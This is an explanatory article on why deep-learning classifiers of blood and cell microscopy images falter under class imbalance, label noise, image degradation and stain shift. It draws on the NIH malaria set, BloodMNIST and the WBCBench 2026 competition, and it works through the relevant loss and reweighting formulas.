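# Reliability of deep-learning classifiers trained on noisy, low-resolution and imbalanced clinical microscopy images

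## From a glass slide to a predicted cell type

Clinical microscopy is the examination of blood, tissue and other specimens under a microscope to diagnose disease. For example, a trained microscopist looks for malaria parasites inside red blood cells or counts the white blood cells of each type. The work is slow and depends on the microscopist's skill. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks to identify cells from photographs. A deep neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A program that outputs one class from a fixed list, such as "infected" or "uninfected", is a classifier.

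Published accuracies for malaria classifiers on single cells commonly exceed 95%. But Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) judged in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* that such methods had largely failed to reach useful deployment, and they said their own group's field-tested software also fell short of clinical demands.

Four recurring defects in the images cause part of the trouble. Class imbalance means some classes have far more training images than others. Label noise means some recorded labels differ from the true class. Image degradation covers blur, sensor noise, poor lighting and lost detail. Domain shift is a difference between the training images and the images the classifier is later used on, such as a change of stain, microscope or laboratory.

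Besides having high average accuracy, a reliable classifier identifies both rare and common classes correctly, and its predictions change little when stain, focus and lighting vary as much as they do in ordinary laboratory work. It is also calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is correct. For example, about nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

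### Smear and stain

To test for malaria, a health worker takes a drop of blood, often from a pricked finger, and makes a thick smear and a thin smear from it. For the thick smear, the worker spreads the drop into a small disc and leaves it unfixed, so the red cells burst. It holds about 30 times as many parasites and other blood elements as an equal area of thin smear, according to *Blood Specimens*, a laboratory guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For the thin smear, the worker pushes the drop along the glass with a second slide. The film tapers to a feathered edge, where the cells lie in a single layer without touching, and the worker fixes them in place with methanol.

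The thick smear is better for finding parasites, and the thin smear is better for identifying their species because it preserves the shape of the parasite and of the red cell around it. In *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016), the World Health Organization (WHO) requires a microscopist to read at least 100 fields of the thick smear, each being the circle visible at one position of the slide, before reporting a negative result. Machine-learning researchers often diagnose from thin smears alone, where single cells are easy to isolate. Delahunt and colleagues object that this is contrary to clinical practice.

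Class imbalance is already present in the blood. A microlitre holds about 5 million red cells, and Delahunt and colleagues estimate that a clinically useful test must work at 100 parasites per microlitre. At that level, there are about 50,000 uninfected cells for every parasite.

Unstained parasites are hard to see, so the next step is to stain the film. The usual stain for malaria is Giemsa, a mixture of eosin and methylene blue, which turns the parasite's nucleus red and its cytoplasm (the rest of the cell body) blue. In *Giemsa staining of malaria blood films* (2016), WHO allows either a 10% solution for 8 to 10 minutes or a 3% solution for 45 to 60 minutes, with water buffered to pH 7.2. Acidic rinse water can remove the colour, and the metallic green scum that forms on the stain spoils any film it settles on.

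Hospital laboratories more often use Wright's stain or the combined Wright–Giemsa for routine blood counts. Wright–Giemsa also reveals malaria parasites, but according to CDC's *Microscopic Procedures for Diagnosing Malaria* it is less dependable than Giemsa for showing Schüffner's dots, the fine stippling in red cells that helps to identify some species. Differences in staining cause domain shift, because a network trained on one laboratory's reds and blues will be applied to different ones elsewhere. Delahunt and colleagues found that even clinics with nominally identical protocols can differ substantially.

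### Lens, camera and crop

The microscopist reads the film through a 100× oil-immersion objective and a 10× eyepiece, which together magnify it 1,000 times. At that power only a thin layer is in focus. WHO tells microscopists to keep refocusing as they move across each field, but a camera usually records a single plane, so parasites at other depths of a thick film are blurred. This is the first step that degrades the image, and each later step that handles it can degrade it further.

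The US National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publishes the NIH malaria cell set, which contains 27,558 single-cell images from Giemsa-stained thin smears. The smears came from 150 patients with *Plasmodium falciparum*, a potentially lethal malaria parasite, and 50 uninfected people in Chittagong, Bangladesh. The makers balanced the set so that exactly half of the images show a parasitised cell, a proportion far from that in a patient's blood.

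In *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*, Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018) described taking the images field by field with an Android smartphone attached to a conventional microscope. In *Clustering-Based Dual Deep Learning Architecture for Detecting Red Blood Cells*, Kassim, Palaniappan and colleagues (2020) used a closely related collection from the same hospital, in which each photograph measures 5312 × 2988 pixels and shows about 200 cells.

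Software then cuts out each cell as a separate image, called a crop. Rajaraman and colleagues used a method that first finds the centre of each cell and then fits an outline around it. It recovered 96.2% of the cells an expert had marked. The team counted it as an error when the method drew one outline around several touching cells. Cells lost at this stage never reach the classifier, so accuracy measured on crops doesn't include them.

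The crops still have to fit the network's input size, and resizing can discard a lot of detail. *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images* (Acevedo, Merino and colleagues, 2020) describes 17,092 images of normal blood cells in eight classes, collected at a Barcelona hospital with an automatic analyser. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) included these images in their benchmark collection, *MedMNIST v2*, as BloodMNIST. They cropped each image to its central 200 × 200 pixels and shrank it to 28 × 28, reducing 40,000 pixels to 784.

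That loss is a choice made for convenience, and it can now be avoided. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists versions of the collection at 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side. The class counts also result from selection. BloodMNIST has 1,218 basophils and 1,214 lymphocytes, although healthy blood contains many times more lymphocytes than basophils. One laboratory stained all the smears with one model of automatic stainer, under quality control meant to keep the colour constant. A good score on BloodMNIST is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work at natural class frequencies or on unfamiliar stains.

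### The expert's label

Label noise enters when a person decides what each cell is. One expert slide reader in Bangkok marked the photographs for the NIH set. The thin-smear photographs listed in the National Library of Medicine's *Malaria Data* have thirteen annotation categories, including debris, stain precipitation, platelet, air bubble and "Unclear". The cropped set has only two categories, and its "uninfected" half includes cells with stain artefacts on them. In *Deep Learning Based Automatic Malaria Parasite Detection from Blood Smear*, Fuhad, Tuba and colleagues (2020) set aside 1,397 crops as mislabelled or suspect after consulting an expert.

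Careful readers can also mislabel cells, because some classes have no sharp border and others have lookalikes. Acevedo and colleagues merged three stages of immature white cell into one class, partly because the differences between them are subjective even for a clinical pathologist. CDC lists platelets lying on top of red cells, and artefacts mistaken for parasites, among the common errors of human readers.

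Networks make a similar mistake. In *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears*, most of the misclassified cells were uninfected ones with debris on top or infected neighbours close by. The network reached an accuracy of 99.8%, but on a test set without the doubtful cells that a clinic cannot exclude. The researchers had removed cells marked "unsure" and kept only those on which every annotator agreed.

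The label must also match the unit being classified, which can be a cell, a field of view, a slide or a patient. The correct label can differ between these levels for the same blood sample. The National Library of Medicine warns users of its data that photographs of a malaria patient's thin smear may contain no infected cells, because the microscopists determined each patient's status from the thick smear. Many "uninfected" crops in the NIH set also come from the slides of infected patients. Copying an infected patient's diagnosis onto every cell would mislabel most of them.

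In tissue microscopy, the only label available is often the patient's diagnosis. In *Towards Classifying Histopathological Microscope Images as Time Series Data*, Hong, Park and colleagues (2025) used images that a camera took at set intervals while a pathologist looked around a slide. One case can yield hundreds of overlapping images. Labelling each is impractical, so the whole sequence gets a single label, which is "malignant" even if only one image shows malignancy.

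An algorithm can find most parasites and still miss most infected patients. Delahunt and colleagues describe four infected patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. If an algorithm finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others, it has found 98% of the parasites but only 25% of the patients. They call this scenario realistic because slides vary so much. Work on the NIH set is limited to individual cells. *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images*, a 2026 paper that still uses the set, describes its task as cell-level classification and does no detection on whole smears.

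### What the network does with a crop

The standard classifier for such images is the convolutional neural network. A colour crop is stored as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. The network's first layer passes small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The result is a map with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The program sets negative values to zero, then pools the map by keeping only the largest value from each 2 × 2 block. Pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the cell but discards some information about exact position.

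Each further layer repeats this procedure on the previous layer's maps. Early filters respond to edges, blobs and colours, and deeper filters respond to combinations of these, such as a dark dot inside a pale disc. The small network that Rajaraman and colleagues built from scratch has three such layers, with 32, 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units that each draw on the whole image.

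At the end stands one raw score *z* for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People usually read *p* as the probability of class *k*, but the formula does not guarantee that it matches the true frequency of correct answers. The values also add up to one whatever the image shows. An air bubble still receives probabilities for "infected" and "uninfected" because the network has no third option.

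Training compares these probabilities with the recorded label by means of the cross-entropy loss. For one image,

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

where *y* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others, so that the loss is simply the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An optimisation routine works through the images in small batches, many times over, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss.

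Two of the four defects, class imbalance and wrong labels, affect training directly through this average. Each image counts equally, so a class with few images has little weight. Because *y* comes from the recorded label, a confident and correct answer on a mislabelled cell incurs a large penalty. A large enough network can eventually memorise even the wrong labels, fitting them one by one without learning a general rule. Researchers therefore divide their images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set held back until the end. This precaution works only if the test images are truly separate from the rest, and crops from one slide are not, because they share its stain and lighting.

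Few medical collections are large enough to train a deep network from scratch, so most teams start with a pretrained one, usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They may freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new final part on the cell images, or they may fine-tune the network by adjusting the pretrained weights as well. Rajaraman and colleagues used the first method with five well-known networks and tested them on patients absent from training. Pretraining helped modestly, and not for every network. The best, ResNet-50, reached 95.7% accuracy against 94.0% for their small network, while Xception reached only 89.0%. All five improved when the team took features from a better-chosen layer, and they suspected that the top layers of very deep networks are too specialised for such a narrow task.

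### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix counts the cells in each combination of true and predicted class. The following counts are invented and describe 1,000 white blood cells of three types, one of which, the basophil, is rare.

| True class | Predicted neutrophil | Predicted lymphocyte | Predicted basophil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophil | 680 | 15 | 5 | 700 |
| Lymphocyte | 13 | 264 | 3 | 280 |
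| Basophil | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all cells on the diagonal, which is 952 of 1,000, or 95.2%. The other common measures apply to one class at a time, and their values for basophils are as follows.

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of true basophils that the classifier finds: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of all other cells that it correctly leaves out of the class: 972 of 980, or 99.2%.
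- Precision is the share of its basophil calls that are right: 8 of 16, or 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40), or 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the mix of cells as well as on the classifier. If the slide had ten times as many neutrophils and lymphocytes, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the 8 false basophil calls would become 80 and precision would fall from 50% to 9%.

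Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, weighted equally regardless of how many cells each class has. In this example, neutrophils score 0.97 and lymphocytes 0.94, but the low basophil score reduces macro-F1 to 0.78. A classifier can therefore have about 95% accuracy while missing more than half of the basophils. If it missed every basophil and made all other calls as before, its accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, to 94.4%.

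## How class imbalance makes a classifier miss rare cells

Suppose a laboratory photographs 10,000 white blood cells, of which 100 (1%) are blasts, immature cells that normally stay in the bone marrow. Blasts in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia. A program that labels every cell "not a blast" is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but it will never detect a case of leukaemia. Its macro-F1 is only 0.497 because its F1 for blasts is zero.

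When classes are imbalanced, ordinary training with cross-entropy loss pushes a network towards missing rare cells. The network's predicted probabilities reflect the class frequencies of the training set. Common classes also supply most of the signal that adjusts the weights, and a few dozen images may not show how varied a rare class is. Moving the decision threshold after training offsets only the effect of class frequency.

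### Class frequency in every prediction

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image *x* belongs to class *y*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

Here *P(x | y)* describes how often cells of that class look like this one, and *P(y)* is the share of the class in the training set. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out, a network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly will output exactly this probability. The rule is easier to use as odds:

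$$\frac{P(\text{blast} \mid x)}{P(\text{other} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{blast})}{P(x \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{blast})}{P(\text{other})}$$

When 1% of cells are blasts, the odds that a cell is a blast, before considering its appearance, are 1 to 99. If its appearance is 20 times as common among blasts as among other cells, the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, and a classifier that picks the more probable class will still call it "other". Such a classifier calls a cell a blast only if its appearance is more than 99 times as common among blasts as among other cells.

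Only about one in six such cells is a blast, so labelling them all "other" produces the fewest errors. But a haematologist would usually rather re-examine several normal cells than miss a leukaemia.

In an invented example, a network gives each cell one score. The scores of ordinary cells follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of blasts follow one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If 100 of 10,000 cells are blasts, the cut-off with the fewest errors is 3.03, which finds 49 of the blasts and raises 12 false alarms. With the same network, a cut-off of 1.5, midway between the curves, finds 93 blasts but raises 661 false alarms, and accuracy falls from 99.4% to 93.3%.

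The midway cut-off means calling a cell a blast whenever its probability of being one exceeds 1%, the frequency of blasts. In experiments on tabular data, *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found that balanced accuracy, the average of the classes' sensitivities, peaked when the cut-off was about equal to the rare class's frequency, for frequencies from 5% to 20%.

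Real networks do not follow the formula exactly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies implied by a network's predictions can differ from the raw counts, so a correction based on the counts may be wrong. The threshold can instead be tuned on validation data, but this requires enough rare examples. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tuned thresholds on 45 tasks, most of them synthetic. Tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.12 when the ratio of common to rare examples was between 15 and 40 to one, but by only 0.045 when it exceeded 100 to one. Musayev suggests that the validation sets at these higher ratios held too few rare examples to set the threshold reliably.

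### Common classes dominate early training

During training, each image pushes the network's score for "blast" up or down. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the push is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 for a blast and 0 for any other cell. An untrained network gives every cell a probability of about 0.5. If the training set has 9,900 ordinary cells and 100 blasts, the ordinary cells push the score down by a total of 4,950, while the blasts push it up by 50. The quickest way to reduce the loss is therefore to lower the blast score for all cells, whatever they look like.

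During training, the 9,900 non-blast cells lower the predicted probability of a blast, and the 100 blasts raise it. These effects cancel when the network gives every cell a 1% probability of being a blast, since 9,900 × 0.01 and 100 × 0.99 both equal 99. At that point the network has learned how rare blasts are but nothing about their appearance.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, observed this stage in a two-class problem with a 60:1 imbalance. The network soon recognised every example of the common class and none of the rare one. They also derived the condition under which a small training step reduces the rare class's loss:

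$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$$

The gradient of a class is the direction and size of the weight change that its examples alone would produce. *C* is the size of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class, and *α* is the angle between the two gradients. Early in training, *C* is roughly proportional to the imbalance. If *C* is 60, a training step improves the classifier on the rare class only when *α* is below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the gradients makes the classifier worse on that class. If the gradients are equally large, the step helps both classes unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

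Small batches make the problem worse. With 1% blasts, about 72% of random batches of 32 images contain no blasts, and most of the others contain only one. Francazi and colleagues showed that the rare class's gradient therefore varies more in direction from batch to batch, and scaling up the gradient does not correct this.

Class imbalance delays the learning of rare classes but does not necessarily limit how well a network eventually learns them. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images for each of two classes and 10 for each of two others. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. Giving the rare digits larger loss weights removed most of the delay. In the paper's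 simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same final result. A team that stops training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the network has learned the rare classes.

### Too few examples to learn a class's variety

Longer training can make a network memorise the rare-class examples, as happened in an experiment reported in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022). A convolutional network trained on an imbalanced set of everyday photographs classified the rare-class training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new images of the same classes.

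Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why overfitting harms accuracy more for rare classes. The last layer of a network places a flat boundary in the space of features extracted by earlier layers. If there are many features relative to the number of images, some boundary will separate the training classes perfectly, even where the classes overlap in reality. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, the fit placed every training example on the correct side of the boundary, at least a minimum distance from it. More than half of the rare-class examples had to be shifted to reach that distance. New examples are not shifted, and many of them fall on the wrong side. The researchers saw the same pattern in photographs processed by a pretrained network.

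Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for features the network failed to learn. In the bell-curve example, suppose poor features halve the distance between the curves, from 3 to 1.5. With the cut-off still midway between the curves, the classifier finds 77 blasts instead of 93, and false alarms rise from 661 to about 2,240. Moving the cut-off can then reduce missed blasts only by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

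Pretraining on a large image collection reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that after researchers fine-tuned all of a pretrained network's weights, new images of rare classes were still widely scattered in its feature space. Correcting for class frequency removes the effect of *P(y)*, the frequency of each class, but doesn't fix a poor estimate of *P(x | y)*, the distribution of images within each class.

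### WBCBench 2026

A public competition tested how far current methods overcome these problems in blood smears. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes its 55,012 images from 493 patients, most or all of whom were being investigated for suspected blood disease. One institution made all the smears, using Wright–Giemsa stain. Each image is 368 × 368 pixels and centred on one white cell. Five haematopathologists sorted the cells into 13 classes and discussed the doubtful ones.

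The organisers kept the natural imbalance between cell types. The training data contained 17,354 segmented neutrophils, the most common mature white blood cell, but only 90 plasma cells and 14 prolymphocytes (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2026, *Synergizing Deep Learning and Biological Heuristics*).

No patient appears in more than one part of the data. The first training set has 8,288 images from 74 patients, and the second has 24,897 from 222. The validation set has 5,350 images from 49 patients, and the test set has 16,477 from 148. The first training set is clean, but software degraded many of the images in the other three sets with blur, sensor noise, cropping and changes of colour or lighting. In the test set, 35% of images are pristine, 45% are mildly degraded, 15% moderately and 5% extremely. Mildly degraded images underwent one to three weak alterations, and extremely degraded images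 underwent three to five strong ones.

Of 241 registered teams, 101 submitted valid predictions, which the organisers ranked by macro-F1. The median entry scored 0.656, seven teams passed 0.70, and the winner reached 0.777. The organisers' own convolutional network, ResNet-50, scored 0.635, and their transformer, Swin-Tiny, scored 0.643. Both networks were trained with larger loss weights for rare classes, so their scores already include a correction for imbalance.

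The table gives the results of the ten best entries for each class, ordered by the number of test images.

| Cell type | Test images | Mean F1 | Lowest to highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophil | 8,188 | 0.984 | 0.981–0.987 |
| Lymphocyte | 4,269 | 0.960 | 0.953–0.964 |
| Monocyte | 1,508 | 0.923 | 0.902–0.936 |
| Blast | 902 | 0.871 | 0.843–0.892 |
| Eosinophil | 492 | 0.968 | 0.949–0.979 |
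| Basophil | 303 | 0.969 | 0.947–0.985 |
| Variant lymphocyte | 253 | 0.625 | 0.570–0.673 |
| Myelocyte | 184 | 0.752 | 0.670–0.784 |
| Metamyelocyte | 175 | 0.637 | 0.566–0.701 |
| Band neutrophil | 138 | 0.423 | 0.319–0.465 |
| Promyelocyte | 48 | 0.498 | 0.430–0.562 |
| Plasma cell | 15 | 0.150 | 0.000–0.800 |
| Prolymphocyte | 2 | 0.590 | 0.000–1.000 |

The winning team, FDVTS_WBC, combined three foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large, varied image collections and then adapted to a task. One of them, DinoBloom, was pretrained on more than 380,000 images of single cells from blood and bone marrow. The team added a separate yes-or-no classifier for prolymphocytes. It also used its networks to label the test images and then trained on those labels, which is called pseudo-labelling.

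Foundation models alone did not determine the ranking. The third-placed team also used DinoBloom, along with extra labelled images, and scored 0.740. Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DinoBloom too, but scored only 0.677 (*Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*). *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the sixth-placed submission, which averaged two ordinary ResNets after stain normalisation and scored 0.708.

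How a team used its network's outputs could matter more than the network itself. In *A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification*, Dai, Ng and Chen (2026) classified each test cell by a vote among the most similar training cells. When the vote decided the broad family first and then the type within it, macro-F1 rose from 0.625 to 0.682, enough for tenth place.

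The second-placed team gained even more from rules for two cell types. Nguyen and colleagues began with five Swin transformers that together reached a macro-F1 of 0.666. Oversampling the rare classes and two other standard remedies for imbalance scored between 0.653 and 0.665, though the team's basic method already included class weights. The researchers then raised the model's scores for plasma cells and prolymphocytes and checked each new candidate with a second pretrained model, which brought macro-F1 to 0.715. Finally, they required a candidate prolymphocyte to have an unusually irregular outline, and a candidate plasma cell to have an off-centre nucleus and the nucleus size and staining typical of its class. These rules raised macro-F1 to 0.771.

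Because macro-F1 weights all classes equally, nearly all of that improvement depends on 17 of the 16,477 test images. Without the improvement, the team would have finished outside the top ten. The organisers call the scores for these two classes statistically unreliable.

### Rare cells that look like common ones

Tian and colleagues conclude that imbalance and look-alike classes, rather than degradation alone, are the main bottlenecks. Class counts alone don't explain the scores. Basophils, with 303 test images, score 0.969, while variant lymphocytes, with 253, score 0.625. Band neutrophils have slightly under half as many images as basophils and score only 0.423. Blasts have three times as many images as basophils but score lower.

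Basophils are easy to recognise because large, dark granules fill the cell. A band neutrophil is a slightly immature neutrophil whose nucleus is still a curved band. As the cell matures, the nucleus narrows in places until it forms separate lobes, and the cell becomes a segmented neutrophil. There is no sharp boundary between the two types.

Bayes' rule explains why a classifier is more likely to miss a rare cell type if it also resembles a common one. The test set has about 59 segmented neutrophils for every band neutrophil. If a cell looks ten times as typical of a band neutrophil as of a segmented one, the odds that it is a band are still only 10 to 59, so a classifier not corrected for the imbalance calls it segmented. Segmented neutrophils also outnumber basophils, by 27 to one, but a cell full of dark granules may be thousands of times as typical of a basophil as of a segmented neutrophil,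 which easily outweighs the difference in frequency.

However, class frequency cannot fully explain the low scores on band neutrophils. Several of the best teams used class weights, balanced sampling or a direct correction for frequency, and none of the top ten scored above 0.465. Such corrections can also worsen other metrics. On their own held-out images, Le and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of a Swin transformer on balanced classes raised balanced accuracy from 69.0% to 80.9% but lowered average precision from 76.4% to 61.9% and also reduced macro-F1.

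Adding examples helped only a little. In *Ensemble of Small Classifiers For Imbalanced White Blood Cell Classification*, Srivastava, Smith and colleagues (2026) added 13,045 images from public collections, including 1,633 band neutrophils and 2,895 plasma cells. Their test macro-F1 rose from 0.667 to 0.677. This is only weak evidence that the problem was more than a shortage of images, because the added cells came from other laboratories, and a network may learn less from them than from cells with the competition's own stain and camera. In the remaining errors, the networks mostly confused related cells, either neighbouring stages of neutrophil development or different kinds of lymphocyte.

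Wrong labels could also explain the low scores. Gitau and colleagues had hospital haematologists review 1,789 training and validation images for which their network's prediction differed from the recorded label. The reviewers judged the label wrong in 54.5% of cases and the network wrong in 34.9%, and considered both answers defensible in the rest. Label errors were concentrated among cell types that look alike, notably cells labelled as segmented neutrophils that the network had classified as band neutrophils. If the test labels contain similar errors, even a perfect classifier would score poorly on band neutrophils.

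The extent of the problem is unsettled. After the competition, the organisers commissioned their own review. That review corrected 257 labels, removed 10 cells and left 74 labels unchanged, according to the description of the dataset that WBCBench later released. Gitau and colleagues' reviewers had found 975 label errors among the disagreements alone.

The effect of degradation is harder to judge because Tian and colleagues publish no scores by degradation level. Basophils and eosinophils score about 0.97 in a test set where 65% of all images are degraded, so degradation does not severely lower the score of every class. But blur could hide the narrow joints between the lobes of a nucleus while leaving a basophil's granules easy to see. Rarity, resemblance to other cells, label noise and lost detail may therefore all contribute to the low score for band neutrophils. The organisers also state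 that blasts and rare cells remain difficult to classify under heavy degradation, but they give no separate figures for this.

One comparison suggests that image degradation is not the main cause of failure on new patients. Nguyen and colleagues' single Swin transformer averaged 0.736 in cross-validation on the training data, but a single-fold model scored 0.639 on the test set. The score dropped even though the test images were slightly cleaner overall than the training images, about 30% of which were pristine. Differences between patients or chance variation in the smallest classes are more likely reasons for the drop.

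The released dataset records the degradation level of every image and includes the clean original of each degraded one. Researchers can now run a classifier on both versions of each band neutrophil image and directly count how many errors disappear on the clean version.

### One dead cell in 270

The imbalance is even more extreme in a laboratory task outside blood diagnosis. Verma, Butter and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Extremely Rare Dead Cells in Fluorescence Microscopy Images*, searched for dead cells among cultured breast cancer cells, using dyes that glow in the nuclei of dying cells. Of 65,527 nuclei, 243 (0.37%) were labelled dead, so a classifier that called every cell alive would be 99.6% accurate.

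The best classifier was a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, with an F1 of 0.617 for dead cells. It found 33 of the 53 dead cells in the test set and raised 21 false alarms, even though the researchers had weighted the loss to account for how rare these cells were and tuned the decision threshold. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.608 using only 27 measurements of brightness and its variation.

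Verma and colleagues also tried to get around the shortage of dead-cell examples by training on live cells only and treating anything unusual as dead. The best of these methods reached an F1 of 0.361, and some found no dead cells. Dead cells were too similar to live ones to stand out, and bright debris could resemble dead cells. Some of the "live" labels may also be wrong, because the software could not match 87 of the experts' 330 dead-cell marks to a nucleus, and the researchers counted every unmatched nucleus as alive.

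With so few examples, results also became unstable. A second network, EfficientNet-B0, found none of the 53 dead cells when the researchers trained it on small crops and left out cells at the edges of the photographs. Its macro-F1 was still 0.499 because it scored well on live cells. When the researchers padded the crops to include the edge cells, the same network found 48 of the 53 dead cells but also mislabelled about 148 live cells as dead. The padding had added only 261 cells to the dataset, all labelled live.

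## Reweighting, resampling and adjusting for class frequency

A team can counter class imbalance by giving rare-class images more weight in the training loss (reweighting), by changing how often each class appears in training (resampling), or by correcting the network's scores for class frequency. These methods work mainly by moving the decision boundary so that the classifier assigns more borderline cells to rare classes. They add no information about what a rare cell looks like, and most of them distort the network's predicted probabilities.

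### Weights based on class counts

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each training image a weight proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of images in its class, so every class has the same total weight in the loss. If a common class has 10,000 images and a rare one has 20, each rare image counts as much as 500 common ones, even if it is atypical or mislabelled. Some teams use weights proportional to 1/√*n* instead, which reduces the ratio to about 22.

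Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed a compromise. They reasoned that the ten-thousandth image of a class adds less than the tenth, because it probably resembles an image already in the set. Suppose a class has *N* distinct appearances, and the first *n* − 1 images cover *E*ₙ₋₁ of them on average. The next image repeats a covered appearance with probability *E*ₙ₋₁/*N* and otherwise adds a new one, so

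$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1}$$

Starting from *E*₁ = 1, this gives the "effective number" of images:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each class gets a weight proportional to 1/*E*ₙ, where *E*ₙ is its effective number of images. With β = 0.999, which corresponds to 1,000 distinct appearances, a class of 10,000 images has an effective number of almost 1,000, and a class of 20 has 19.8. The weights therefore differ about 50-fold, compared with 500-fold under inverse-frequency weighting. Setting β to 0 removes the weighting, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency.

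The best β varies widely between datasets. Cui and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday photographs with 10 and 100 classes, after removing images to create imbalance. On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 imbalance, the best settings used strong weighting (β = 0.9999) and cut the error rate from 29.6% to 25.4%. On CIFAR-100 with a 200:1 imbalance, the same β raised the error of ordinary cross-entropy training from 65.2% to 74.5%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the narrower classes of CIFAR-100 have fewer distinct appearances and so need a smaller β. Another possible reason is that the smallest classes there have only two or three images, too few to learn from at any weight.

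The method also assumes the same *N* for every class, because there is rarely enough data to estimate it separately. This assumption is doubtful for blood cells, because basophils look much alike while blasts vary widely, so 100 images cover more of the variation among basophils than among blasts.

### Focal loss and margin losses

Focal loss weights images by difficulty instead of by class. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the labelled class:

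$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Here *p*ᵧ is the probability the model gives the labelled class, and γ is often 2. A cell with *p*ᵧ = 0.1 has 22 times the cross-entropy loss of a cell with *p*ᵧ = 0.9, but about 1,770 times the focal loss. Rare cells tend to be harder to classify, so focal loss should increase their influence on training.

However, the focal loss formula contains no class counts, and a short calculation shows that it does little to correct for class imbalance. With two classes, the prediction that minimises the average focal loss is above 50% exactly when the true probability is above 50%. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same decisions as with cross-entropy, but its probabilities would be less extreme. With γ = 2, a cell that has a 1% chance of being a blast would get a probability of about 15%. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. At a 100:1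 imbalance, focal loss alone had error rates of 29.6% to 30.4%, against 29.6% for cross-entropy. Focal loss also gives difficult images more influence, and these include mislabelled ones.

Margin losses require the network to be right by a certain distance. The margin of an image is the score of its labelled class minus the highest other score. The label-distribution-aware margin loss, LDAM, subtracts an amount Δ from the labelled class's score before computing the loss, and Δ is larger for rare classes:

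$$\Delta_k = \frac{C}{n_k^{1/4}}$$

The constant *C* sets the overall size of the margins. If the class of 20 images has a margin of 0.5, the class of 10,000 has a margin of about 0.11. The larger margin leaves more room around the few known rare cells for new ones that look slightly different. But the direction and extent of that variation are unknown, and a fixed margin helps little if the rare class overlaps with a common one.

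### Repeating or discarding images

Oversampling repeats rare-class images, and undersampling leaves out common-class images. Averaged over many batches, showing an image 500 times as often has the same effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 500. In practice, reweighting can make training less steady, because the occasional batch that contains a rare cell produces a very large step. Balanced sampling puts rare cells in nearly every batch, so its steps vary less in size.

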